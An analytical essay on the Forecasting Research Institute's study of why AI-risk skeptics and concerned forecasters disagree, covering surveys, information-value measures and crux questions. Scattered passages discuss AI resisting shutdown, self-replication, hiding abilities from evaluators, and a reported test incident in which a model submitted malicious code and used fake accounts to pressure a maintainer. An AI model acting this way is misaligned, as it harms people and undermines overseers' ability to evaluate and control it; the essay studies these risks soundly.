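At the end, FRI checked for misunderstanding by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's summary of the skeptics' case was close to what the skeptics themselves wrote: extinction requires many things to go wrong, killing every last person is hard, the case for danger is mostly theoretical, and people have controlled dangerous technologies before. For the concerned side, the skeptics listed rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, competitive pressure on developers to be careless, and instrumental convergence, the idea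 that acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

A reader who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results noticed that the skeptics' summary omits the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive, some of them unlikely. The omission is serious because this argument directly answers the skeptics' favourite point about how many things must go wrong. The skeptics could repeat most of the reasons for concern, but they seem to have missed why their opponents thought disaster was the default outcome.

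The report's summary describes this part of the study as "moderate" evidence that poor engagement does not explain the disagreement, but its conclusion calls the evidence "strong." "Moderate" seems right, because FRI compared the two sets of summaries itself, without independent judges, and some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics.

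A larger survey seems at first to support the idea that skeptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people working in machine learning or AI safety. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The better people knew the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Field also asked about scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew that term well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

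The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run in the opposite direction, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it. About a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, who know these terms and worry more, and they may account for much of the pattern. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

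Field's survey included a small experiment on whether information changes people's views about AI risk. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Agreement with statements about AI risk moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Less than five minutes of reading is a poor test of whether better information would persuade people, but FRI's skeptics had about 80 hours and their views barely changed either.

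An event at Harvard in March 2026 had more effect. Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's most pessimistic reviewers, gave a 13-minute talk on his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 people answered the same questions before and afterwards. One question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

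| How much attendees already knew about the arguments | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

On this evidence, the arguments mainly persuade people who are new to them. FRI's skeptics already knew the arguments from months on the tournament and the reading they did afterward, so their lack of movement is about what one would expect from the Harvard results. The ten experts, only two of whom changed their answers, are too few to show that expertise makes people harder to persuade.

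But the Harvard results do not support Field's explanation of skepticism. Before the talk, attendees who knew little about the subject gave much the same estimates as those who knew a lot. Both groups had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, so the newcomers were probably quite unlike the machine learning researchers who had never heard of instrumental convergence. Attendees answered again immediately after hearing one of the book's authors speak, when some may have felt pressure to agree, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

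Measured in odds, the Harvard audience and the skeptics in FRI's study shifted by similar amounts. The average estimate at Harvard rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. The Harvard shift is much larger in percentage points because that audience started near 50% and the skeptics started near 0.1%.

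### Expectations for 2030 and for the next thousand years

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the best single question resolving by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, averaged over its possible answers. The groups did not mainly disagree about the next few years, so waiting until 2030 was unlikely to show who was right.

Part of the reason is that a skeptic at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving to 1%, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. FRI also asked participants about each question only separately, and several surprises together might move them much further.

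The groups differ more clearly in their longer-run forecasts. At a participant's suggestion, FRI surveyed everyone about a range of outcomes by 2100. "Powerful AI" in these questions means AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
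| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in human well-being | 2% | 4% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

The groups' probability estimates differed 600-fold for an AI setting out to exterminate humanity, but only 17-fold for people using AI to do it. The skeptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about misuse that makes life much worse without killing everyone. Their low extinction estimates come mostly from doubt that AI systems will have goals that lead to killing everyone and be able to achieve them, rather than from a general belief that AI is harmless or that people will use it well.

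The skeptics argued that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and that few of them require human extinction. One skeptic, called Blake in the report, pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned group replied that an AI would not need to hate people. It might want the resources they depend on, regard them as a possible threat, or destroy their environment during some huge project. Humans have wiped out many species without meaning to. Another skeptic, Gus, put the chance that a sentient AI would seek extinction at 15%, and thought some fellow skeptics would find that high. Someone who accepts 15% for that step needs strong doubts about other steps to reach an overall estimate below 1%.

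One such doubt is about how long AI will take to become dominant. FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never", meaning they thought it less than 50% likely ever to happen. Yet the groups had given almost the same probability, 88% and 90%, that powerful AI would exist by 2100.

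FRI read the skeptics' explanations and interviewed three of them about what they thought would happen during those centuries. The skeptics expected a long tail of important tasks to keep needing people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They thought physical skills would lag behind mental ones, and that an AI would need those physical skills to gain power over resources. Some expected developers to run short of useful training data. Others thought governments might restrict powerful AI, or that it might cost too much to use widely. The concerned group answered that AI could pay or blackmail people to act for it instead of using robots, and that once it reached human level it would speed up its own development.

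These arguments explain why the skeptics expect a delay, but not why they expect it to last about 350 years. Rosenberg and colleagues call their own explanation of the length preliminary. The length matters because a skeptic who came to expect only a 30-year delay would have to rely much more on AI systems having harmless goals.

The groups also disagreed about economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. The highest skeptical forecast, 11.2%, was below the lowest concerned forecast, 15%. Ten participants said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Growth that fast would show that AI had become extremely powerful, but also that people had kept control of it for long enough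 to profit.

Over a thousand years, the medians for severe harm from AI come much closer together, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The concerned group expected little of that harm to begin after 2100, putting 3% on the following century and 1% on the eight centuries after that. The skeptics put 12% and 20% on the same periods. (Medians for separate periods do not have to add up to the median for the whole.)

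Rosenberg and colleagues count this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less about longer periods and a broader set of harms. The groups may agree less than their medians suggest. The harms range from extinction to very low well-being, so the 30% and the 40% could refer to quite different events. The skeptics' median for misuse that lowers well-being by 2100, for example, was 4%, more than a hundred times their median for any of the routes to extinction. Nearly all the evidence that anyone can forecast politics well comes from questions that resolve within two years, so a probability for the year 3023 may reflect little more than the length of the period.

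### Long chains in opposite directions

Much of the argument was not specific to AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humans would die out within decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

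Teshi, a concerned participant, argued that skeptics multiply the probabilities of the steps to extinction while concerned people multiply those of the steps to survival, so each side gets a low figure for the outcome it has broken down. Soares had made a similar objection to Carlsmith's six steps. In the final survey, three skeptics named the long chain of events leading to extinction as their main disagreement with the other side. If Teshi is right, more discussion of the individual steps would not have helped much, because the two groups were estimating different sequences of steps.

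Rosenberg and colleagues also observed that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the announcement doubted that this was a difference in worldview, arguing that it is a general habit of mind if concerned people reason this way about everything, and may be special pleading if they do it only about AI. Another reader thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while someone who expects a break with it has to give a long explanation of why.

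A third reader accepted that account but thought it did not help the concerned group's case. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, the reader argued, and failing to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record is strong evidence against such an argument. The same reader suspected the concerned group of bias, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. The point about track records is weaker now than it was in 2024, because when FRI scored the tournament in 2025, superforecasters had done worse than the experts on AI progress, the part of this dispute where their record is most relevant. The point about bias is harder to assess, because skeptics also have something to lose by conceding, including a reputation for not being carried away.

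Of FRI's four explanations, worldview has the least direct evidence. FRI's researchers noticed recurring themes in the discussions but did not measure anyone's worldview, and the explanation gains support mainly because the other three left so much of the gap unexplained. The researchers list some untested alternatives, including personality. The skeptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, and early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. FRI suggests running the same exercise on a subject other than AI to find out whether trust in long arguments is a general trait.

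### How other adversarial collaborations have turned out

Adversarial collaborations rarely end with one side converting to the other's view, so the small amount of movement over eight weeks does not necessarily mean the method failed. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics, whether either side had changed its beliefs by the end. (Philip Tetlock also worked on FRI's study.) About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify as either.

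Even the 34% is a high estimate, because it includes scholars who thought that their opponent had shifted position. None of the 29 said that the results favoured the other side more than their own, though they cannot all have been right, and five complained that their opponent had not shifted far enough. Some of this may be self-serving, as Kahneman's experience suggests. But one person who had refereed several projects thought the results had not justified a complete change of mind, because they tended to show that each side was right under some conditions and had exaggerated beforehand.

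Most of the scholars still rated the research as better than their other projects, and none rated it worse. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those would want the right opponent or question. The sample is biased in the method's favor, because everyone in it had finished or nearly finished a project. Isch and colleagues contacted people from a collaboration that had broken down, but none replied.

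By a simple count, FRI's participants were more flexible than these scholars, since 15 of the 22 changed their estimates, excluding the typing error. But a forecaster can record a change of a hundredth of a percentage point, while a scholar asked about changed beliefs will probably mention only changes that seem important enough. FRI's measurements are better in one respect, because it recorded everyone's estimate before and after. Isch and colleagues recommend this for future research because their own results depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

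The more important difference is that the scholars had run experiments together and had new data to argue about, while FRI's participants had only each other's arguments and the news. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves say that people who start from different priors and receive little new evidence should not be expected to converge. The eight weeks would correspond to the stage of a scientific collaboration at which opponents agree on a test, and the results of this test will arrive by 2030.

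Requiring rival groups to agree on a test can make the test less informative, a problem researchers have met in the study of consciousness. *INTREPID*, an adversarial collaboration between supporters of rival theories, needed experiments for which every theory made a prediction. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* notes that this requirement can lead to compromise experiments that test only a side issue, and that some theories need extra assumptions to make any prediction. FRI's participants faced a stricter version of this problem, because their questions had to make sense to both groups and resolve 70 years before the catastrophe they disagreed about.

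## How the participants' cruxes were scored, and where they stand now

The participants in the 2023 study spent much of their eight weeks looking for events that would change somebody's mind. Together with FRI's staff, they came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI also borrowed a few from AI experts in a parallel project. Every two weeks the staff turned about eleven of the most promising ideas into forecasting questions, and participants spent roughly ten minutes on each. This produced 33 quick questions. The staff then wrote four questions in more detail, and participants spent about an hour on each:

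- Will evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down?
- Will AI cause two disasters of increasing size within three years of each other?
- Will the US government adopt at least five of twelve AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy?
- Will world output exceed its previous record by more than 15% in a single year?

The growth question runs until 2070 and all the others until 2030.

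For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. FRI used these two numbers and each participant's overall estimate to calculate the risk if the event did not happen.

Participants forecast some subjects in both a quick and a detailed version, and their answers show how rough a ten-minute forecast can be. The quick version of the policy question required only four of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas. The median skeptic gave it 15% and the median concerned participant 65%. The detailed version required five, a harder condition to meet, yet the skeptics' median rose to 50% while the concerned group's fell to 36%. On the two disasters, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate to 37% according to the quick forecasts and lowered it to 17% according to the detailed ones. Some participants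 skipped some of the quick questions, which may explain part of the difference, but small differences between the scores below deserve little weight.

### Value of information

A useful crux has to have a fair chance of going either way, and the answer has to matter. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two requirements in a measure called value of information (VOI), which is the expected divergence between a person's updated forecast and their current one. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux,

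VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p lies from an old one q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

VOI is zero when the forecast does not change. It also equals the improvement a forecaster expects in their logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. FRI preferred logarithms to percentage points because it thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a move from 15% to 18%.

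In the study's own example, Alice puts catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and in that case she would go up to 28%. Her other answers then fix what she must believe if AI shows no such ability:

(20% − 35% × 28%) / 65% = 15.7%

With base-10 logarithms, the move from 20% to 28% is a divergence of 0.00797, and the move from 20% to 15.7% is one of 0.00267. So

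VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

FRI judged the size of 0.0045 by comparing it with the value of a perfect question, whose answer would let Alice know for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. With Alice at 20%, a perfect question is worth 0.217, so the crux's 0.0045 is 2.1% of the maximum. That would have put the crux among the concerned group's best, though it looks tiny for news that could move her by eight percentage points.

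The comparison with the maximum matters most for the skeptics. A perfect question would score 0.24 for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already almost sure of the answer.

### What each side wanted to know

The table gives the median share of the maximum for the questions that ranked highest for either group, except the growth question.

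| Event by 2030 | Concerned group | Skeptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk figures | 2.43% | 0% |
| At least two of the US, China, the EU and Russia fight a declared war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
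| The tournament's superforecasters reach a median of 5% or more for extinction from AI | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| An AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it seeks power | 0.38% | 0.04% |
| The US and China join a body that promotes AI safety standards | 0.71% | 0.03% |

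Each group would change its estimates most if its own peers changed theirs. The median concerned participant would drop to 6% if the alignment researchers became much less worried, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question would not change their estimates. One of them, Gus, reasoned that these researchers think so differently that a change in their views need not change anyone else's. The concerned group would give at least some weight to the superforecasters' views.

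A crux of this kind is not much help to an outsider. If superforecasters are waiting for other superforecasters to become worried, we still don't know what evidence would worry the others.

The remaining questions are more informative about the dispute. The concerned group wanted to know whether researchers would learn to align AI and whether dangerous abilities would appear. The skeptics, who had argued that killing everyone is very hard, wanted to know about weapons that could do it and about AI systems that seek power in practice, not only in theory.

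Much of the ranking is noise because each group had only eleven people. FRI tested the ranking by resampling the participants thousands of times, counting some people more than once and leaving others out. The concerned group's top questions mostly kept their ranks. Among the skeptics' questions, the one about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples, and much of the order below it could be chance. The order also depends on the measure. The skeptics' question about evaluators ranks eighth by median VOI, the measure FRI used, but second by median share of the maximum.

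A participant's highest-scoring question often scored much higher than any group median. It scored at least 5.3% of the maximum for half the concerned participants, and at least 9.5% for half the skeptics. For a skeptic whose estimate is 1%, a score of 9.5% is roughly like an event with a 20% chance of happening that would raise their estimate to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. People on the same side had different top questions, so the medians understate how much each person expected to learn by 2030.

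Six questions were worth nothing to the median participant in either group:

- whether AI alone will write five review articles in respectable journals and five apps that reach Apple's top ten
- whether the US economy will grow by an average of 4% a year or more from 2023 to 2030
- whether researchers will publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing instrumentally convergent subgoals, such as acquiring resources
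- whether 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other experts will agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals
- whether AI will divide Democrats and Republicans as sharply as the environment does
- whether the US government will require testing of AI systems before deployment

Rosenberg and colleagues had expected some of these to matter more. Over half the participants in each group saw no clear link between 4% growth and AI risk, and several noted that the US economy had grown that fast before. The wording of the cruxes may also explain some low scores. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, but one concerned participant thought examples would be so easy to produce that four of them would prove little. A new testing requirement can reduce the danger and also be a sign that the danger has grown, so a zero for required testing doesn't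 mean that participants considered testing useless.

### Red flags

An event that would be alarming but is very unlikely gets a low VOI score. One question was about two disasters, where the first had to kill 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and the second had to kill 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. The median skeptic gave this a 0.25% chance, and would raise their estimate of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if it happened. Multiplying 0.25% by 1.3% gives about 0.003%, so this scenario accounts for about a thirtieth of the skeptic's total risk, and learning that it will not happen would barely lower the estimate.

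FRI calls such events red flags. A finding that AI can replicate and resist shutdown was another red flag for the skeptics. Their median risk estimate given that finding was 1%, although the typical individual change was smaller, from 0.1% to 0.25%. There were also green flags. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 2% if alignment had a widely accepted solution in principle, and to 8% if developers built a capable language model that provably never describes violence. Some of them explained that the proof would matter because it would show how well people understood these models, not because it concerned violence.

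VOI is useful for deciding which research to fund before 2030, because it takes into account how likely the research is to turn up something. Red flags matter more for designing an alarm, since an alarm can be worth having even when the danger it detects is unlikely.

### The coherence limit

There is a limit to how much a skeptic can expect to learn from any event. The rule that caps a 0.1% skeptic's chance of later reaching 1% at 10% is

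P(C) × P(U|C) ≤ P(U)

Even 10% is too high for most people, because it requires the risk in all other futures to be zero. A skeptic who would still see a 0.05% risk in those futures can give the upward move only about a 5% chance. The limit holds for any combination of events, so asking several questions at once doesn't raise it.

During the study, one skeptic saw about a 50% chance of changing their forecast by 2030 and was almost sure that any change would be upward. They then realised that their current forecast was probably too low and multiplied it by ten.

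FRI checked the answers for the same mistake and asked people to correct it. Out of 647 sets of forecasts, it discarded six that were still impossible and another seven that implied the risk would be exactly 0% or 100% if the event did not happen. Four of the discarded sets were for the question about superforecasters changing their minds, more than for any other question.

The limit applies to what people expect of themselves. They can still be surprised, and an opponent can consistently expect them to be. The two sides could bet on whether evaluators would find the dangerous abilities, since the median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic gave it 1%. When FRI recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for the event, the median rose about 120-fold.

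### Value of discrimination

VOI is about one person. To find out whether an answer would bring two people closer together, Rosenberg and colleagues defined the value of discrimination (VOD). They begin by measuring how far apart the two people are now. They take what Alice would gain in logarithmic score by adopting Bob's forecast if Bob were right, and add what Bob would gain by adopting Alice's if Alice were right. If Alice's forecast is p and Bob's is q, the sum is D(q, p) + D(p, q), which simplifies to

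disagreement = (p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q)

VOD is the amount by which this is expected to shrink:

VOD = disagreement now − [m × disagreement if C + (1 − m) × disagreement if not C]

Alice and Bob usually disagree about how likely C is, so m is a compromise, calculated by converting the geometric mean of their odds to a probability. The two should end up closer together if the VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative.

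Suppose Alice is 99% sure of AGI and puts doom at 60% whether or not it arrives. Bob puts both AGI and doom at 1%, but he would raise his doom estimate to 60% if AGI arrived and lower it to 0.4% if it did not. Their disagreement is now 1.28. It would vanish if AGI arrived and rise to 1.53 if it did not. The compromise between their AGI forecasts is 50%, so the VOD is 1.28 − 0.5 × 1.53, or about 0.52. Learning whether AGI arrives would remove an expected 40% of their disagreement.

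None of the real questions came near that. The best was whether ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models have all three of the abilities in the first detailed question. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. FRI calculated the VOD of every question for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The ARC Evals question, in its quick or detailed version, was the most helpful for 49 pairs. The runner-up, about an AI that writes and releases a better AI without asking, was the most helpful for seven.

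The median pair consisted of a skeptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability is 22.2%, and the VOD is 5.35% of the current disagreement. Reducing the 22.7-point gap by 5.35% leaves 21.48 points, the figure FRI reports. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, so the gap shrinks by roughly one point on either calculation.

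Blake's forecast would hardly change, so the gap would widen or narrow mainly because Yael's did. If evaluators find the abilities, the gap grows to 30 points. It is expected to shrink only because evaluators will more likely not find them, which would lower Yael's forecast. Yael does not expect a lower forecast on average, since a consistent forecaster's possible future forecasts must average out to the present one. Using Yael's own 31.5% probability of the finding instead of the compromise figure, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, and using Blake's 15% it falls to 20.9. The whole expected reduction therefore comes from giving some weight to Blake's view that the finding is unlikely.

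The same mechanism explains why the question about alignment researchers increased expected disagreement. It had the lowest median VOD, at −10.33% of the current disagreement. In the median pair, the concerned participant Riley would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved their figures and rise to about 34% if they didn't. The skeptic Claire would stay at 0.0000001% in both cases and saw only a 1% chance that the researchers would change their minds. The compromise probability of a halving is below 5%, so Riley would probably become more worried while Claire's estimate stayed the same.

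Participants disagreed about what a finding by evaluators would mean. Kim, a skeptic, would raise their estimate from 0.02% to 5%, fearing an AI that spreads like a virus and nobody can hunt down. Ume, from the concerned group, would lower theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI would be clever enough to hide such abilities and a harmless one would show them when asked. James, another skeptic, pointed out that a model might only barely meet all three criteria. Others suspected that safety organisations have an incentive to announce a positive result.

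### The questions in December 2026

Some of the events the questions asked about have already happened, with about four years to go. The table shows the median answers from 2023 and each group's risk estimate if the event happens and if it does not.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / skeptical | Concerned risk: yes / no | Skeptical risk: yes / no | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.75% | 0.12% / 0.10% | Happened |
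| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% | Arguable |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% | Open |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% | Open |
| The median superforecaster reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% | Open until a survey in 2030 |

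(A group's medians for yes, no and overall risk can come from different people, so they need not fit together exactly.)

The mathematics question named the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each. An AI system had to be "responsible for" a solution to at least one of them, meaning people had found the key pieces by prompting it.

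Two Millennium problems were solved within eleven weeks. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) discussed it the next day. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is also on Hilbert's list. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later, after several independent programs had checked it.

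The only remaining dispute is how much credit the AI deserves. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge as having found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On Navier–Stokes, readers of Computational Complexity stressed that human mathematicians had already found a promising approach. But the crux's wording allows for human guidance, since someone has to write the prompts, and requires only that the key pieces came from the AI. A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy makes the formal ruling, and it is hard to see how it could decide that neither result qualifies.

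The skeptics, who were mostly superforecasters, had given this twice the probability that the concerned group did, so their forecast was closer. In the tournament, by contrast, superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

Going by the 2023 forecasts, the news should change almost nobody's risk estimate. The question scored 0.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median skeptic. The concerned group's median risk estimate was slightly lower with a solution than without one. But these forecasts may underestimate the effect. They did not distinguish a solution in 2026 from one in late 2029, and participants never said what they would think if two such problems were solved in one autumn. Someone who expected powerful AI to take decades has more reason to reconsider now than the question allowed for. Participants were also not very good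 at predicting what would change their minds, as their reaction to GPT-4 during the study showed.

The question on code, written by the forecasting site Metaculus, asks whether an AI will be able to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines". Alpöge's proof is a computer program of 17 million lines that dozens of people have compiled without errors. Computational Complexity observes that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves because AI can generate it. If Claude wrote most of the program, as its length suggests, the 10,000-line threshold is no longer an obstacle.

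"Reliably" and "bug-free" are harder to settle. Lean rejects any step that does not follow, so an AI can keep trying until the checker accepts its work. Most software has no such checker, and a program can run without errors while doing something its users never wanted. One success, however large, also doesn't show how often an AI would succeed on a new task. Even an undisputed yes would change the estimates little, leaving the median concerned participant at 25% and the median skeptic at 0.12%, the same figure the skeptic would have given after a no. Only a failure to write such code by 2030 would have changed the concerned group's estimate much.

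**Autonomy.** The best shared crux requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models can make workable plans to copy themselves, can obtain what they need to keep running, and can resist being shut down outside a controlled environment. The tests must use real-world or close to real-world conditions.

In July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This happened during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. The institute, which published an analysis in October, said that no harm resulted. The fake accounts might count as a modest example of acquiring resources, but the question also requires that a model be able to copy itself and escape shutdown, and the incident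 showed neither ability.

The result will depend heavily on how hard the shutdown must be to evade. A capable AI could fairly easily rent space for spare copies from several cloud companies. Hiding on hardware whose owners are looking for it would be far harder, and one concerned participant, Zoe, gave a low probability partly because cloud computing leaves so many records. Under the rules, evaluators set their own standard of success, so two projects could examine the same model and disagree. If they do, a panel decides what most evaluators believe.

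The July incident comes closer to meeting the conditions of another question, which was among the skeptics' top five. That question is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power. Qualifying behaviour includes hacking and manipulating people on the AI's own initiative, and the model's actions resemble both. But the answer is yes only if the developer also tries to disable or destroy the system in response. Stopping a test run is a weak example of that, and releasing a newer model doesn't count.

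**Required testing.** The question is whether the US government implements regulation requiring testing before deployment. Voluntary agreements with AI companies, state laws and other countries' laws would not count. The groups' median forecasts were 80% and 10%, one of the widest gaps for any event. The outcome can show which group understands American politics better, but it would not change either group's median forecast of extinction, so the question was a poor choice for finding out why they disagree about that risk.

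**Superforecasters' views.** The skeptics' best question was whether the tournament superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100, which was 0.38% in 2022, would reach 5% by 2030. Nobody can answer it before then, when FRI would have to survey them again. A newer figure suggests little movement so far. The 0.88% that Robins used in August 2026 for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is close to the 0.73% the superforecasters gave in 2022, though the people surveyed may not be the same. If the superforecasters' median is still below 5% in 2030, the skeptics' median would fall to 0.02% and the concerned group's to about 17%. Both groups would be less worried, but in odds they would be further apart than in 2023.

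## Conditional trees and the search for informative early signs

Participants in the 2023 study found their cruxes by arguing with opponents. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues describe another method, which the Forecasting Research Institute tried between May 2022 and October 2023. Its researchers interviewed people one at a time and asked which events over the coming decades would most change their estimate of the risk.

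In a conditional tree, each fork is an event that either happens or doesn't by a certain date, and the end of each branch gives the probability of extinction given the outcomes along that branch. An event only has to be informative about that probability, whereas all six of Carlsmith's premises must be true for his catastrophe to occur.

### From an interview to a tree

FRI interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI safety, AI governance or machine learning. Thirteen of them put the risk above 10% and only one put it below 1%, so FRI added three superforecasters with lower figures. Each interview lasted about an hour and usually followed one path towards disaster:

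1. The interviewee estimated the ultimate question, the probability that AI reduces the human population to fewer than 5,000 before 2100.
2. They suggested events that might happen by an early date, often 2030, and would be a strong sign of danger. An event had to be at least 10% likely.
3. They chose one and gave a new probability of extinction on the assumption that it happened.
4. They did the same for later dates, looking for stronger and stronger signs.

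FRI's staff turned these ideas into 75 questions with precise rules. One expert had imagined AI systems locking large numbers of people out of some important part of life, perhaps through a blacklist, while the authorities failed to respond properly. FRI called this "administrative disempowerment". The answer is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in one country do any of the following:

- freeze the assets of 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for a year
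- keep 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
- bar 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year

The final wording of the question leaves out the failed response. The question could also resolve as yes because of a bank's careless fraud detection alone. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over suspected financial crime, though a yes would require AI to freeze them for a year.

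FRI then pruned the 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all veterans of the 2023 study, spent about a minute on each. The experts had less time, so five people who knew them well guessed which questions they would find informative. The guesses were poor. As a check, FRI had kept two random questions from the lower half of the rankings, and one of them, about AI buying goods on its own, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. The superforecasters' best question was one that FRI had pruned and later restored. The pruning may have removed other good questions too.

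The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven concerned experts each answered three or six randomly chosen questions, so each question they saw received only four to six expert answers.

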